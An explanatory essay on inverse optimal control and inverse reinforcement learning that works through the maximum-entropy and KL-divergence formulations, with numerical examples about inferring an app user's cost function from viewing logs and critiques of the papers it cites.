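# Inferring a person's true cost function from observed behaviour: inverse optimal control in its maximum-entropy and Wasserstein formulations

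## The problem of working back from behaviour to a cost

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for estimating what a person wants from a record of what the person did. The methods assume that the behaviour minimises some cost, a number that is low when things go the way the person would like. The analyst cannot observe this cost, so they look for one that would make the recorded behaviour the best available. Control engineers posed the problem in the 1960s for feedback controllers and soon applied it to people steering machines. Roboticists later used it to teach robots from demonstrations. *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control* (Wang, Song and Zha, 2018) applies it to online services, using logs of television viewing, reviews, forum discussions and tweets. The paper treats each user as someone solving an optimisation problem and tries to learn the user's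 "true cost function". A method of this kind always returns some cost, but it is harder to establish whether that cost is the true one.

### One person and one app

Suppose a company logs what a woman opens in its news and film app on her phone, and when. Wang and colleagues worked with a similar log from a television streaming service, which recorded about 2.4 million viewing events over eleven months, across 7,100 viewers and 436 programmes.

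The *state* is everything about her situation at a given moment that matters for what comes next, such as the hour, what is on the screen, how long she has been watching and how tired she is, though a log rarely includes tiredness. An *action* is what she does in that state, such as opening a headline, starting a film or closing the app. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state, usually with some chance involved. For example, starting a film at ten in the evening makes it likely that she is still awake at midnight. A second film starting automatically is also part of the dynamics. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70 per cent chance of starting another episode when one has just ended at eleven at night. A *trajectory*, written τ, is one recorded sequence of her states or actions, such as those from a single evening.

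A *cost function*, c, assigns each state a number that we assume the person wants to keep small. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its states. Machine-learning papers more often use a *reward*, which is a cost with the sign reversed, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the reward. Many models also include a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a cost once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, a cost of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and a cost of 10 the day after counts as 8.1.

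### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The *forward problem* is to find the best behaviour for a given cost. With the dynamics fixed, one looks for the policy that makes

E[ c(s₀) + γ c(s₁) + γ² c(s₂) + … ]

as small as possible, where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and E is the average over whatever chance the policy and the dynamics involve.

Suppose that at ten in the evening the woman can either start a film or read the news for ten minutes and go to bed. The film costs her 1 that evening and 6 the next morning, when she is tired. The news is duller and costs her 3 that evening, but only 2 the next morning. The total cost is 1 + 6γ for the film and 3 + 2γ for the news. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 6.4 and 4.8, so she should read the news. With γ = 0.3 they are 2.8 and 3.6, so she should watch the film.

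The *inverse problem* is to find a cost that makes given behaviour optimal. Suppose the log shows that she watched the film, and an analyst who knows the other three numbers wants to find m, the cost of the tired morning. The film was the best choice only if 1 + γm ≤ 3 + 2γ. If the analyst assumes γ is 0.9, m can be at most about 4.2. But if she is in fact the impatient person, with γ = 0.3 and m = 6, that limit is well below the true cost. Even in this small example, the choice gives only an upper bound on m, and the bound depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of the model. The discount factor γ is one such assumption, and Zheng (2023) says in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the field has not studied it well.

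AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates inferring costs from behaviour to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices. The difference it identifies is that work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas here each choice changes the situation in which the person makes the next one. For example, the woman who starts a film at ten partly determines her options at midnight.

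### From linear controllers to Markov decision processes

In the early 1960s, control engineers could compute the best controller for a linear system with a given quadratic cost, but they had no principled way to choose that cost. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, report that some designers tried one cost after another until the resulting controller looked good. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal.

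He considered only linear systems with one control variable, constant linear feedback and quadratic costs. He found that a stable control law for such a system is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. The return difference is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, and when its absolute value is above one, feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. The restrictions matter because, as Obermayer and Muckler point out, one can call any controller optimal, even an unstable one, if one is free to choose any cost.

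Obermayer and Muckler, working under a NASA contract, then applied the method to people. Their data were mathematical models that earlier experimenters had fitted to human operators tracking a signal by hand. In the simplest case an error x shrinks by itself at rate a while the operator applies a correction u in proportion to it:

dx/dt = −ax + u,  with u = −Kx.

Suppose the operator minimises the integral of Qx² + u² over time, where Q is the weight on error relative to effort. Solving the forward problem gives the best K for each Q. Solving it backwards gives

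Q = K(K + 2a),

so an engineer who has measured K and a can calculate how much the error must matter to the operator. An operator who corrects harder has a larger K and therefore a larger Q. The formula depends on setting the weight on effort to one, since multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the behaviour as it was. In systems with more state variables there were too few equations for all the unknowns, and they had to set the weights on products of different variables to zero as well.

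The results were uneven. Each of the eight models from one experimenter's data had at least one negative weight, as if the operator wanted that variable to move further from zero. Obermayer and Muckler suggested, among other things, that the operators had responded to quantities missing from the fitted models, or that people minimise something other than a quadratic cost. This was an early sign that the calculation can produce weights even when it relies on a wrong description of the person.

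Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for Markov decision processes, models with states and actions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Let V(s) be the expected total discounted cost from state s onwards under the observed policy. If the cost c depends on the state alone, the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states whose average V is no higher than it would be under any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the standard equations for an optimal policy. Since V is linear in c, the condition is a list of linear inequalities in c, one for each state and each rejected action.

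A cost of zero everywhere satisfies every condition on the list, and so do many nontrivial costs. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used a heuristic to address it, choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse alternatives. Kalman had wanted the complete set of costs. To say what a particular person wants, we have to choose one cost from that set, and we need some reason for the choice beyond the behaviour itself.

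The subject has two names, inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, because it began in two fields. Control engineers already had optimal control, which they used to minimise costs over continuous quantities such as angles and torques. Computer scientists had reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and they worked with finite lists of states and actions. Inga, Köpf and colleagues note in *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method* that the two became similar once inverse reinforcement learning had methods for continuous variables. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats both as parts of a larger problem, inferring an observed agent's internal model, including its beliefs. Wang and colleagues use the name inverse optimal control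 but describe each user as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Other things to learn from the same log

The company with the app could copy the woman's policy directly, without looking for a cost. This is called *behaviour cloning*. The company would train a model to map each state to the action she took there, just as it would train one to map photographs to labels. The best-known early success is ALVINN, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units that learned to turn road images into driving actions and later drove across North America (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*).

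Cloning is simple, but Wang and colleagues criticise it for needing a lot of data and for cascading errors. A clone that simulates her evening will at some point open something she would not have opened. That puts the simulation in a state that is rare or absent in the log, where the clone has little to go on and is more likely to make another error, and the next state is even less like those in the log.

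The company could also fit a statistical model of the events and their times. A common choice is the *Hawkes process*, in which each event raises the chance of more. The rate at which she opens items at time t is

h(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

with the sum running over her earlier openings at times tᵢ. Here μ is her background rate, α is the jump in the rate after each opening, and β sets how quickly the jump fades. If μ is one opening an hour and α is two, a single opening triples the rate for a moment. Such a model captures very well the way one headline turns into six. It contains nothing about why.

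Wang and colleagues argue that event models of this sort may not be expressive enough, because users are optimising. As an argument about fit, this is weaker than it seems, because solving the forward problem for any cost yields a policy that a sufficiently flexible clone or event model could also learn from enough data. As long as the app doesn't change, a cost can reduce the amount of data a modeller needs, but in principle it cannot predict anything the alternatives could not.

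The difference appears when circumstances change, for example if the company stops films from starting automatically. The clone and the Hawkes process describe her behaviour under the old dynamics, and neither has a part that an engineer could adjust for the new ones. An engineer who has her cost can substitute the new dynamics and solve the forward problem again. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost for foot placement from expert demonstrations and could then use it to plan footsteps on different terrain. Reusing her cost this way assumes that it stays the same when the dynamics change, and that she adapts to the change as the model does. The main experiments in Wang and colleagues do not test this, because they score each method on how highly it ranks the item a user chose in held-out events from the same service.

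A cost also describes what the person wants, often briefly. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the reward is often much more succinct than the optimal policy in tasks that involve planning. The woman could confirm or dispute the claim that a tired morning is twice as bad as a dull evening, but a table of her opening probabilities at every hour of the night gives her no such claim to assess.

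### What "true" could mean

In Kalman's question, no cost is the true one, because every cost for which a controller is optimal counts equally. With a person, there may also be a fact about what produced the choices. Wang and colleagues take "true" in this sense when they say they want the cost that "drives the observed behavior".

Taken literally, that view means that something in her nervous system represents the cost and that her brain minimises it, which Inga and colleagues report as a common belief about human movement. A looser reading is only that she chooses as if she were minimising the cost, whatever goes on inside her. Calling the cost "true" then means little more than that it keeps predicting her choices in new circumstances.

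On either reading, the analyst has no true cost to check the estimate against. Inga and colleagues faced this problem in a small experiment. Five people turned a steering wheel for 90 seconds so that a marker on a screen followed a moving reference. Each person's cost was a weighted sum of the squared tracking error, the squared speed of the wheel and the squared torque. With the weight on torque set to one, the weight on error was 28.8 for one participant and 14.2 for another. Unable to check the weights directly, the researchers compared the movements that each cost implies with the recorded ones. For three of the five participants, somebody else's cost reproduced the movements slightly better than their own did. These reversals mean little, because the margins were tiny and the fitting procedure did not directly minimise the difference between implied and recorded movements. It is more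 troubling that Inga and colleagues took a high weight on error as a sign of skill. Someone who follows the reference closely may care more about accuracy or may just be better at steering, and weights fitted to the movements do not distinguish between the two.

Failing to recover the true cost is harmless for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for an engineer who wants a machine to do the expert's job, but not for a psychologist who wants to know what the expert cares about.

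"True cost" can also mean the cost that the person would endorse on reflection. The woman with the app may watch films until one in the morning most nights and tell a friend that she would rather have slept. The late film then has a low cost under the function that generates her choices but a high cost under the one she would endorse. Wang and colleagues estimate the function that generates choices, but they justify the work by the hope of making platforms more useful to people and improving their experience, which depends at least partly on what people would endorse. If the company recommends films according to the function that generates her choices, it will tend to give her more late nights. Her log contains only her choices, so estimating what she would endorse requires a further assumption about how her choices relate to her wishes.

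## Modelling a person as an optimiser with a cost of changing habits

To link choices to costs, Wang and colleagues assume that a person weighs how good an outcome is against how hard it is to depart from their default behaviour. The woman with the news and film app may sleep better after an evening of news and still watch films most nights, because changing her routine takes effort. An analyst who wants to know her cost has to work out how much of her behaviour comes from it and how much from her routine.

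### The objective

In the model, the person chooses a distribution Q over trajectories. For this woman, that means choosing how often she has each kind of evening. She picks the Q that minimises

E_Q[c(τ)] + λ D(Q, P).

The term E_Q[c(τ)] is the *state cost*, the average cost of an evening under the probabilities in Q. Wang and colleagues do not discount later costs, so with the numbers used earlier, a film evening costs her 1 + 6 = 7 and a news evening 3 + 2 = 5. If the state cost were the whole objective, she would read the news every night.

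P is her *baseline behaviour*, which Wang and colleagues describe as the behaviour of users "without any optimization". D(Q, P) is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from it. Multiplying D(Q, P) by the weight λ gives the *control cost* of departing from the baseline. Wang and colleagues, who write λ as γ, suggest that this cost could be the money and time needed to change her original behaviour.

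They try two choices of D, the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, but a cruder one is enough to show how the terms interact. Suppose that she has only two kinds of evening, that by default she would watch a film on 80 per cent of them, and that D is the square of the change in that share. If q is the share of film evenings she chooses, her total cost is

7q + 5(1 − q) + λ(0.8 − q)².

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = 0.8 − 1/λ. With λ = 10 she watches films on 70 per cent of evenings, with λ = 5 on 60 per cent, and with λ = 2 on 30 per cent. When λ is at or below 1.25, she watches none.

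When λ = 5, she watches films on three evenings out of five, but under the model she prefers the news. The evidence is that she watches films less often than she would by default. Someone who looked only at her choices would conclude that she prefers films.

The control cost also has a technical purpose. Without it, the best Q would put all its probability on the lowest-cost evening, and a single recorded evening of another kind would contradict the model. Wang and colleagues therefore call the term a regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps a solution from becoming too extreme. They also interpret it psychologically, in terms of time and money, which is a stronger claim. If the control cost is one the woman really bears, then λ and P are facts about her that an analyst can get wrong.

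The objective places no limit on which Q she can choose. A real person chooses actions, and the dynamics then produce the next state, partly by chance. In this model she chooses the probabilities of whole trajectories, so she can change even the odds of a friend ringing at nine, subject to a penalty. The dynamics enter the model only through P. This weakens the case for reusing her cost when the app changes, because an engineer would also need a new P to predict what she will do when films stop starting automatically.

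### From the objective to an estimate

The analyst estimates the cost function by repeating two steps. The first is to take a candidate cost with parameters θ and compute Q_θ, the distribution of trajectories that a person with that cost would choose. The second is to adjust θ to bring Q_θ closer to the recorded trajectories.

In the example, let g be the amount by which a film evening costs more than a news evening. Minimising the total cost gives a predicted share of film evenings of 0.8 − g/(2λ). Suppose the log shows films on 60 per cent of evenings and the analyst assumes that λ is 5. Setting g = 1 gives a predicted share of 70 per cent, which is too high, and g = 3 gives 50 per cent, which is too low, but g = 2 matches the log. The analyst has recovered the difference between the two costs, 7 and 5, but not the costs themselves. The recovered difference also depends on λ, since an analyst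 who assumed λ = 10 would get g = 4 from the same log.

Wang and colleagues represent the cost by a neural network, so they cannot solve for it directly. They need to know how Q_θ changes when θ changes slightly, and since Q_θ is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, this puts one optimisation inside another. They use the same measure to compute Q_θ and to adjust θ, either the KL divergence twice or the Wasserstein distance twice. But when the analyst computes Q_θ, D is an assumption about what change costs the woman, whereas when the analyst adjusts θ, the measure only scores how far the prediction is from the data. The analyst could therefore consistently believe that one measure describes her effort and that another is a better way to fit a model.

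### An optimiser and a learner

Wang and colleagues describe their approach as "treat user as a reinforcement learning algorithm", but the modelled user is better described as the end result of such an algorithm. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and the objective contains no trials, results or changes of policy. The woman in the model already knows what every kind of evening costs her and has already found the best Q, and every trajectory in the log comes from that Q.

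The difference may be small for some logs, but viewers in the television data had eleven months to discover programmes. Suppose the woman joins the service without knowing what films she likes. In her first thirty evenings she watches ten thrillers, ten comedies and ten documentaries, and for the next thirty she watches only thrillers. Her log then contains forty thrillers, ten comedies and ten documentaries. A model that assumes one fixed Q will infer that she has a modest liking for comedies and documentaries, when she actually tried them and gave them up.

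*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation mathematically, and also mentions a viewer who is still finding out which films they enjoy. A *learner* repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward, while a *predictor* sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function at every step. What the predictor can be sure of learning depends on how the learner learns.

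One way to describe a competent learner is through *regret*, the reward that the learner has missed by not taking the best action from the start. In the *stateless* case, where the learner faces the same choice every time, the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·R(a*) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)],

where a* is the best action and a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions taken. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to the woman and anything else 0.4. Her twenty other evenings cost her 0.6 each, so her regret is 12, or 0.2 per evening over sixty evenings. If she goes on watching thrillers until evening 600, her regret is still 12, now only 0.02 per evening. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret stays below some function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

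With such a learner, a predictor can find the best action with a simple rule that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else. Anyone who acts on this estimate copies the learner one step late. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the copier loses what the learner lost plus at most 1 for the first step, when there is nothing to copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the copier's total loss the best-response distance, and it is at most 1 + f(T). In the example it is at most 13, however long the woman watches.

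They state a similar bound, |S| + f(T), for environments with |S| states, where the copier repeats whatever the learner last did in the current state. Their one-sentence argument seems to need an extra condition. If a wrong first guess in a state can lead somewhere with no way back, the copier may lose far more than 1 for that state.

The rule works because the best-response distance depends only on the action that the estimate ranks highest. The estimate contains almost no information about what the woman likes, since it gives comedies and documentaries a reward of zero whatever she thinks of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to do better in general. Their proof uses a learner who always takes the same action, like a viewer who has watched a thriller every night since joining. Such a viewer may love thrillers and find everything else worthless, or she may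 like everything equally. She has no regret in either case and her log is identical, so any estimate close to one of these reward functions is far from the other. With two actions and the rewards in the proof, the error in the worse case averages at least 0.35 per step, and more data does not reduce it. This is a worst-case result, and a learner who explores in a known, systematic way might reveal more, but a predictor who knows only that the learner has low regret cannot count on that.

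The result is different for a learner who approaches a soft-optimal policy. This learner chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(β R̂(a)), where R̂ is the learner's current estimate of the reward and β sets how strongly the learner favours better actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that R̂ converges to the true reward R. Even after it has converged, the learner continues to choose worse actions some of the time, and the probabilities satisfy

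R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log( p(a) / p(b) ).

Suppose the woman settles at 70 per cent thrillers, 20 per cent comedies and 10 per cent documentaries, with β = 1. A thriller is then worth log 3.5, or about 1.25, more to her than a comedy, and a comedy about 0.69 more than a documentary. The predictor estimates these differences by counting how often each action occurs and taking logarithms. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the predictor also needs a *normalisation*, such as requiring the rewards to add up to a fixed number. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error goes to zero.

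This guarantee holds only if the predictor knows β, and only once the learner has taken every action at least once. The bound also gets looser as her rarest action gets rarer. If that action comes up one evening in a hundred instead of one in ten, the bound is about ten times as loose.

The two results differ because the two learners make different mistakes. A no-regret learner makes large mistakes less and less often, and the log may eventually contain only the best action. A soft-optimal learner with a fixed β keeps making them. In the example, the woman loses about 0.45 per evening on average for as long as she uses the app, so she is not a no-regret learner. She chooses worse options exponentially less often, and this known pattern lets the predictor measure how much worse they are from how often she chooses them. A person who becomes very good at getting what she wants may therefore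 reveal less about her preferences.

The difference matters in practice for a recommender. Suppose the service loses the rights to its thrillers. An estimate that identifies only her best action does not help the service decide what to offer next, whereas the soft-optimal estimate ranks comedies above documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly say that one may want a reward that still leads to the desired behaviour in a different environment. They also acknowledge that soft-optimal choice is not itself a model of learning, and that a person would have to know the rewards perfectly to follow it perfectly. The KL version of the model in Wang and colleagues has the same exponential form, so preferences can also be inferred with it from the relative frequency of the options a person takes less often.

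### Do users learn from rewards?

The best evidence on whether people online behave like reward learners concerns posting, where researchers can count *likes* as rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

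This model of posting on social media is adapted from a model of rats pressing a lever for food. The person chooses how long to wait before the next post. Posting in quick succession has an effort cost. Waiting also has a cost, because the person misses likes, and each day of waiting costs more for someone who usually gets more likes. After each post, the model subtracts these two costs from the likes received. If the result is negative and the person had waited longer than the previous time, the next wait tends to be shorter.

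For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate. Gaps between posts were about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the person's estimated rate of reward was high. On the forums they were between 8 and 18 per cent shorter. When the researchers sorted people into four groups by their estimated parameters, one group barely responded to likes.

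A model that assumes a constant posting rate is easy to outperform. Someone who posts more over a busy summer and happens to gain followers in the same months would look like a reward learner, even if they posted for other reasons. Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes during a 25-minute session. The researchers gave each person between 0 and 9 likes per post in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013). Because the researchers set the number of likes, this is better evidence that likes affect posting, although it comes from one short session with invented feedback.

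*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) later fitted the same model to data from 16,613 Instagram users. The average learning rate, the parameter that sets how strongly likes change later behaviour, was 44 per cent higher among adolescents than among adults, but individuals varied so much that the two groups overlapped almost entirely (d = 0.08, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). In an experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. The experiment found no evidence that likes affected posting speed differently in the two age groups, though one would expect a difference if adolescents learned faster from likes.

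Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared the reward-learning model with stronger alternatives. They fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users, using 1,138 for exploration and the other 1,558 for a preregistered analysis. In one model, the posting rate drifted gradually. In another, people repeated the average gap between their own recent posts, regardless of the likes they received. The best models in both samples combined this kind of habit with learning from likes. People who posted more often relied more on habit, as did men and older users.

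These findings support part of Wang and colleagues' account. An objective that combines a state cost with a control cost describes someone for whom reward and routine compete, and Turner and colleagues found that a mixture of this sort fits better than either influence alone. But in Turner and colleagues' model, habit changes with the person's recent behaviour, and users are still adjusting to likes as they post. The 2018 model keeps P fixed and assumes that people have already settled on the best Q.

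Learning of this kind would be hard to detect in the Twitter data that Wang and colleagues used, which contain 550,000 tweets and retweets by 280,000 users, an average of about two each. Lindström and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten posts, and the people Turner and colleagues studied had at least eighty.

Lindström and Turner and their colleagues also assumed that likes are the reward and tested whether behaviour follows them, whereas in inverse optimal control the analyst has to infer the reward from behaviour. Evidence that likes influence posting does not show that an analyst who didn't already know about likes could discover them from posting times. It also does not rule out other reasons for posting, such as self-expression and relationships, which Lindström and colleagues acknowledge.

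### Is the behaviour consistent with any cost?

Before estimating a cost function, one can check whether any cost function would explain the data. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, ran this check on data from about 140,000 videos. They used a utility, which is a quantity the person wants to be large, like a reward. They also assumed that learning about a video takes attention and included a cost for that attention.

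Each "agent" is a group of users who comment on the same category of video, such as music or news. The state is whether the video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action is one of six, depending on whether the video got at least 100 comments and whether it got more likes than dislikes, fewer, or about as many.

A group passes the test if two conditions hold for some utility function. First, given the beliefs each action reveals, no other action would have given the group higher utility on average. Second, the group could not have raised its total utility by swapping the way it attends to one category with the way it attends to another.

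Hoiles and colleagues report that about 56 per cent of categories pass, but they tested pairs of categories, and 45 of the 153 possible pairs (29 per cent) passed. These 45 are all the possible pairs from ten of the eighteen categories, and those ten are the 56 per cent. In support of their conclusion, the ten categories contain 90 per cent of the videos, and by their measure the other pairs failed only narrowly.

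When Hoiles and colleagues drop the condition on attention and require only that each action be the best one given the group's beliefs, all eighteen categories pass. On these data, the claim that people maximise some utility is therefore consistent with every category, and the test can fail only because of the extra assumption about attention. However, a utility that is the same for every outcome satisfies both conditions as Hoiles and colleagues write them, so a category can fail the full test only if the computation somehow rules that utility out. Ng and Russell found the same degeneracy.

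Hoiles and colleagues also used the estimated utilities to predict behaviour in held-out videos, with a reported accuracy of 83 per cent. They numbered the six actions from 1 to 6 and counted a prediction as accurate if it came within two of the right number. Two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 6 are that close two-thirds of the time. The numbering is also a poor measure of how similar the actions are, since actions 3 and 4 differ in both the number of comments and their sentiment. The prediction was exactly right in 28 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for random guessing.

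Even a group that passes the test comfortably may not contain anyone who maximises the group's utility, since the data combine many people's reactions to each video. The test therefore gives little support to the claim that an individual viewer is optimising. It does show that a wide range of behaviour is consistent with minimising some unspecified cost, which is why nearly all the content of a model like Wang and colleagues' comes from its assumptions about D, λ and P.

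### Where the baseline comes from

P is the hardest of these assumptions to justify, because nobody can observe a person "without any optimization". If people do optimise, as Wang and colleagues maintain, then every log records behaviour that is already optimised.

Wang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained baseline trajectories for their experiments. They write that the baseline behaviour of users typically comes from models of event timing, such as the Hawkes process, or from equations with random noise. They count it as an advantage that their method needs only samples from P and no formula for it, but the analyst still needs a source for those samples. They leave to future work the case in which the analyst has no information about the baseline, which is the usual situation for a company that has only a log.

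The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the example with λ = 5 and films on 60 per cent of evenings, the estimated extra cost of a film evening is g = 10(p − 0.6), where p is the baseline share of films. An analyst who knows that the person's baseline is 80 per cent gets g = 2 and concludes that the person prefers the news. An analyst with no information about the baseline might treat both kinds of evening as equally likely, as the usual maximum-entropy methods do with trajectories. Then p is 0.5 and g is −1, so the analyst concludes from the same log that the person prefers films.

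The analyst could instead fit a Hawkes process or some other model to her own log and use that as the baseline. If the model fits well, p is close to 0.6 and g is close to zero. A better baseline leaves less for the cost to explain, and whatever cost remains partly reflects the baseline's errors. Using her recent average, like the habit in Turner and colleagues, has a related effect. The cost then explains why her behaviour changed, so a film habit she has had for ten years would contribute nothing to it. If the baseline is the average of all users, the cost describes how she differs from other people, which may be useful to a recommender but is a different quantity again.

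The missing information also makes the experiments harder to interpret. If the baseline trajectories came from a good model of event timing, some of the success in predicting users' choices may be due to that model rather than the cost. The comparison with imitation methods that use no such baseline would then be uneven.

A more modest baseline would be behaviour without likes. Instagram has let people hide the likes on their accounts since 2021, as da Silva Pinho and colleagues mention. A platform could hide likes from a random selection of its users, record how they post, and use that behaviour as P for everyone else. These users would still have their own reasons for posting, so P would no longer represent behaviour without optimisation, and the recovered cost would describe only what likes add.

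## The maximum-entropy formulation

Wang and colleagues first try the KL divergence as a measure of the control cost, which gives an explicit formula for the person's best behaviour. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which a lot of later work builds on, uses a special case of that formula but justifies it differently.

### The KL divergence as a price

The KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is

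D(Q, P) = Σ Q(τ) log( Q(τ) / P(τ) ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories and the logarithm is natural. Each term compares the probability of a trajectory under Q with its probability under P, and the sum averages these comparisons using the probabilities in Q.

By default, the woman with the news and film app would watch a film on 80 per cent of evenings and read the news on the rest. If she cuts films to 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. Cutting them to 30 per cent gives 0.58, and giving them up gives log 5, or 1.61. The control cost is λ times the divergence.

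The divergence is not symmetric. If her baseline were 60 per cent and she moved up to 80, it would be 0.09 instead of 0.10. The divergence is also infinite whenever Q assigns some probability to a trajectory that has zero probability under P. If her baseline contains no documentaries, the model predicts that she will never watch one, however low its cost. An analyst who builds P from a short log therefore has to assign some probability to evenings missing from the log.

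### The formula for the best behaviour

The person in the model picks the Q that minimises E_Q[c(τ)] + λ D(Q, P). Since c(τ) equals −λ log exp(−c(τ)/λ), the state cost can go inside the logarithm of the divergence, and the objective becomes

λ Σ Q(τ) log( Q(τ) / [P(τ) exp(−c(τ)/λ)] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to one. They add up to Z = E_P[exp(−c/λ)], the *normalising constant*. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution,

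Q_θ(τ) = P(τ) exp(−c(τ)/λ) / Z,

and turns the objective into λ D(Q, Q_θ) − λ log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best Q is Q_θ. The lowest total cost she can reach is

−λ log E_P[exp(−c/λ)].

Wang and colleagues derive the same result from Jensen's inequality. The minus sign is missing from the statement of the bound in their appendix but appears in the derivation that follows. One can check the sign with a case in which every evening costs 5. No change of behaviour can lower the cost, so the lowest total must be 5, and the expression with the minus sign gives 5.

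The formula multiplies the baseline probability of each kind of evening by a factor that shrinks exponentially as its cost rises. With the earlier costs of 7 for a film evening and 5 for a news evening, the odds of a film are 4 exp(−2/λ) to one. With λ = 2, she watches films on about 60 per cent of evenings, and her total cost is 6.41, compared with 6.6 at her baseline. The share of films falls to 35 per cent with λ = 1 and 7 per cent with λ = 0.5. This share never reaches zero, whereas the squared penalty in the earlier example eliminated films entirely once λ was small enough.

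Costs enter the formula only through c/λ, so the recovered cost depends on the λ the analyst assumes, as it does with the squared penalty.

### Earlier versions of the formula

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) derived both the exponential formula and the minimum cost in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, about a decade before Wang and colleagues wrote that the mathematical reasoning for this form of distribution is "nonexistent in previous works". The 2009 paper studies control problems in which a system has "free" dynamics and departing from them incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence, an approach known as *KL control*. It traces this kind of solution to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

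One of their examples shows how λ can change behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Two hunters move around a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, for a reward of 2, but catching the stag takes both of them and is worth 10. By default the hunters wander at random. With λ = 0.1 they meet at the stag, and with λ = 10 each goes for a hare. An observer who saw them going for hares and assumed a low λ, so that departing from random wandering carried little penalty, would underestimate what the stag is worth to them.

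Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, inferred costs from behaviour in the same setting, with a baseline that need not be uniform. They also showed that the maximum-entropy method is the special case with a uniform baseline. Wang and colleagues present this result as their own without citing Dvijotham and Todorov. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula differently, by looking for the distribution closest to a baseline, in KL divergence, among those that reproduce certain averages in the demonstrations.

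The 2018 paper applies the formula to a wider range of processes, including Hawkes processes. This extension matters for modelling online behaviour but needs no new mathematics, because the derivation above does not depend on how P arises.

### The argument from maximum entropy

The *entropy* of a distribution is H(Q) = −Σ Q(τ) log Q(τ). It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. If there are N possible trajectories and P gives each a probability of 1/N, then D(Q, P) = log N − H(Q). Paying for divergence from a uniform baseline is therefore the same as being rewarded for entropy, and the formula reduces to

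Q_θ(τ) = exp(−c(τ)/λ) / Σ exp(−c(τ′)/λ),

with the sum in the denominator over all trajectories τ′. This is the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), at least when actions have certain outcomes.

The original argument for the model uses the principle of maximum entropy rather than the effort of changing behaviour. The analyst describes each trajectory by some *features*, such as the number of films in an evening, and requires the model's average features to match those in the log. Many distributions satisfy this requirement. The principle, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to choose the one with the highest entropy, so that the analyst assumes as little as possible beyond what the data require.

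Suppose the woman's log records four films a week and never more than two in an evening. She could be watching one film on each of four evenings, or two on each of two evenings. The maximum-entropy distribution with this average has no film on four evenings out of seven, one film on two, and two films on one. Each additional film halves the probability, so with λ = 1 the model assigns each film a cost of log 2, or about 0.69.

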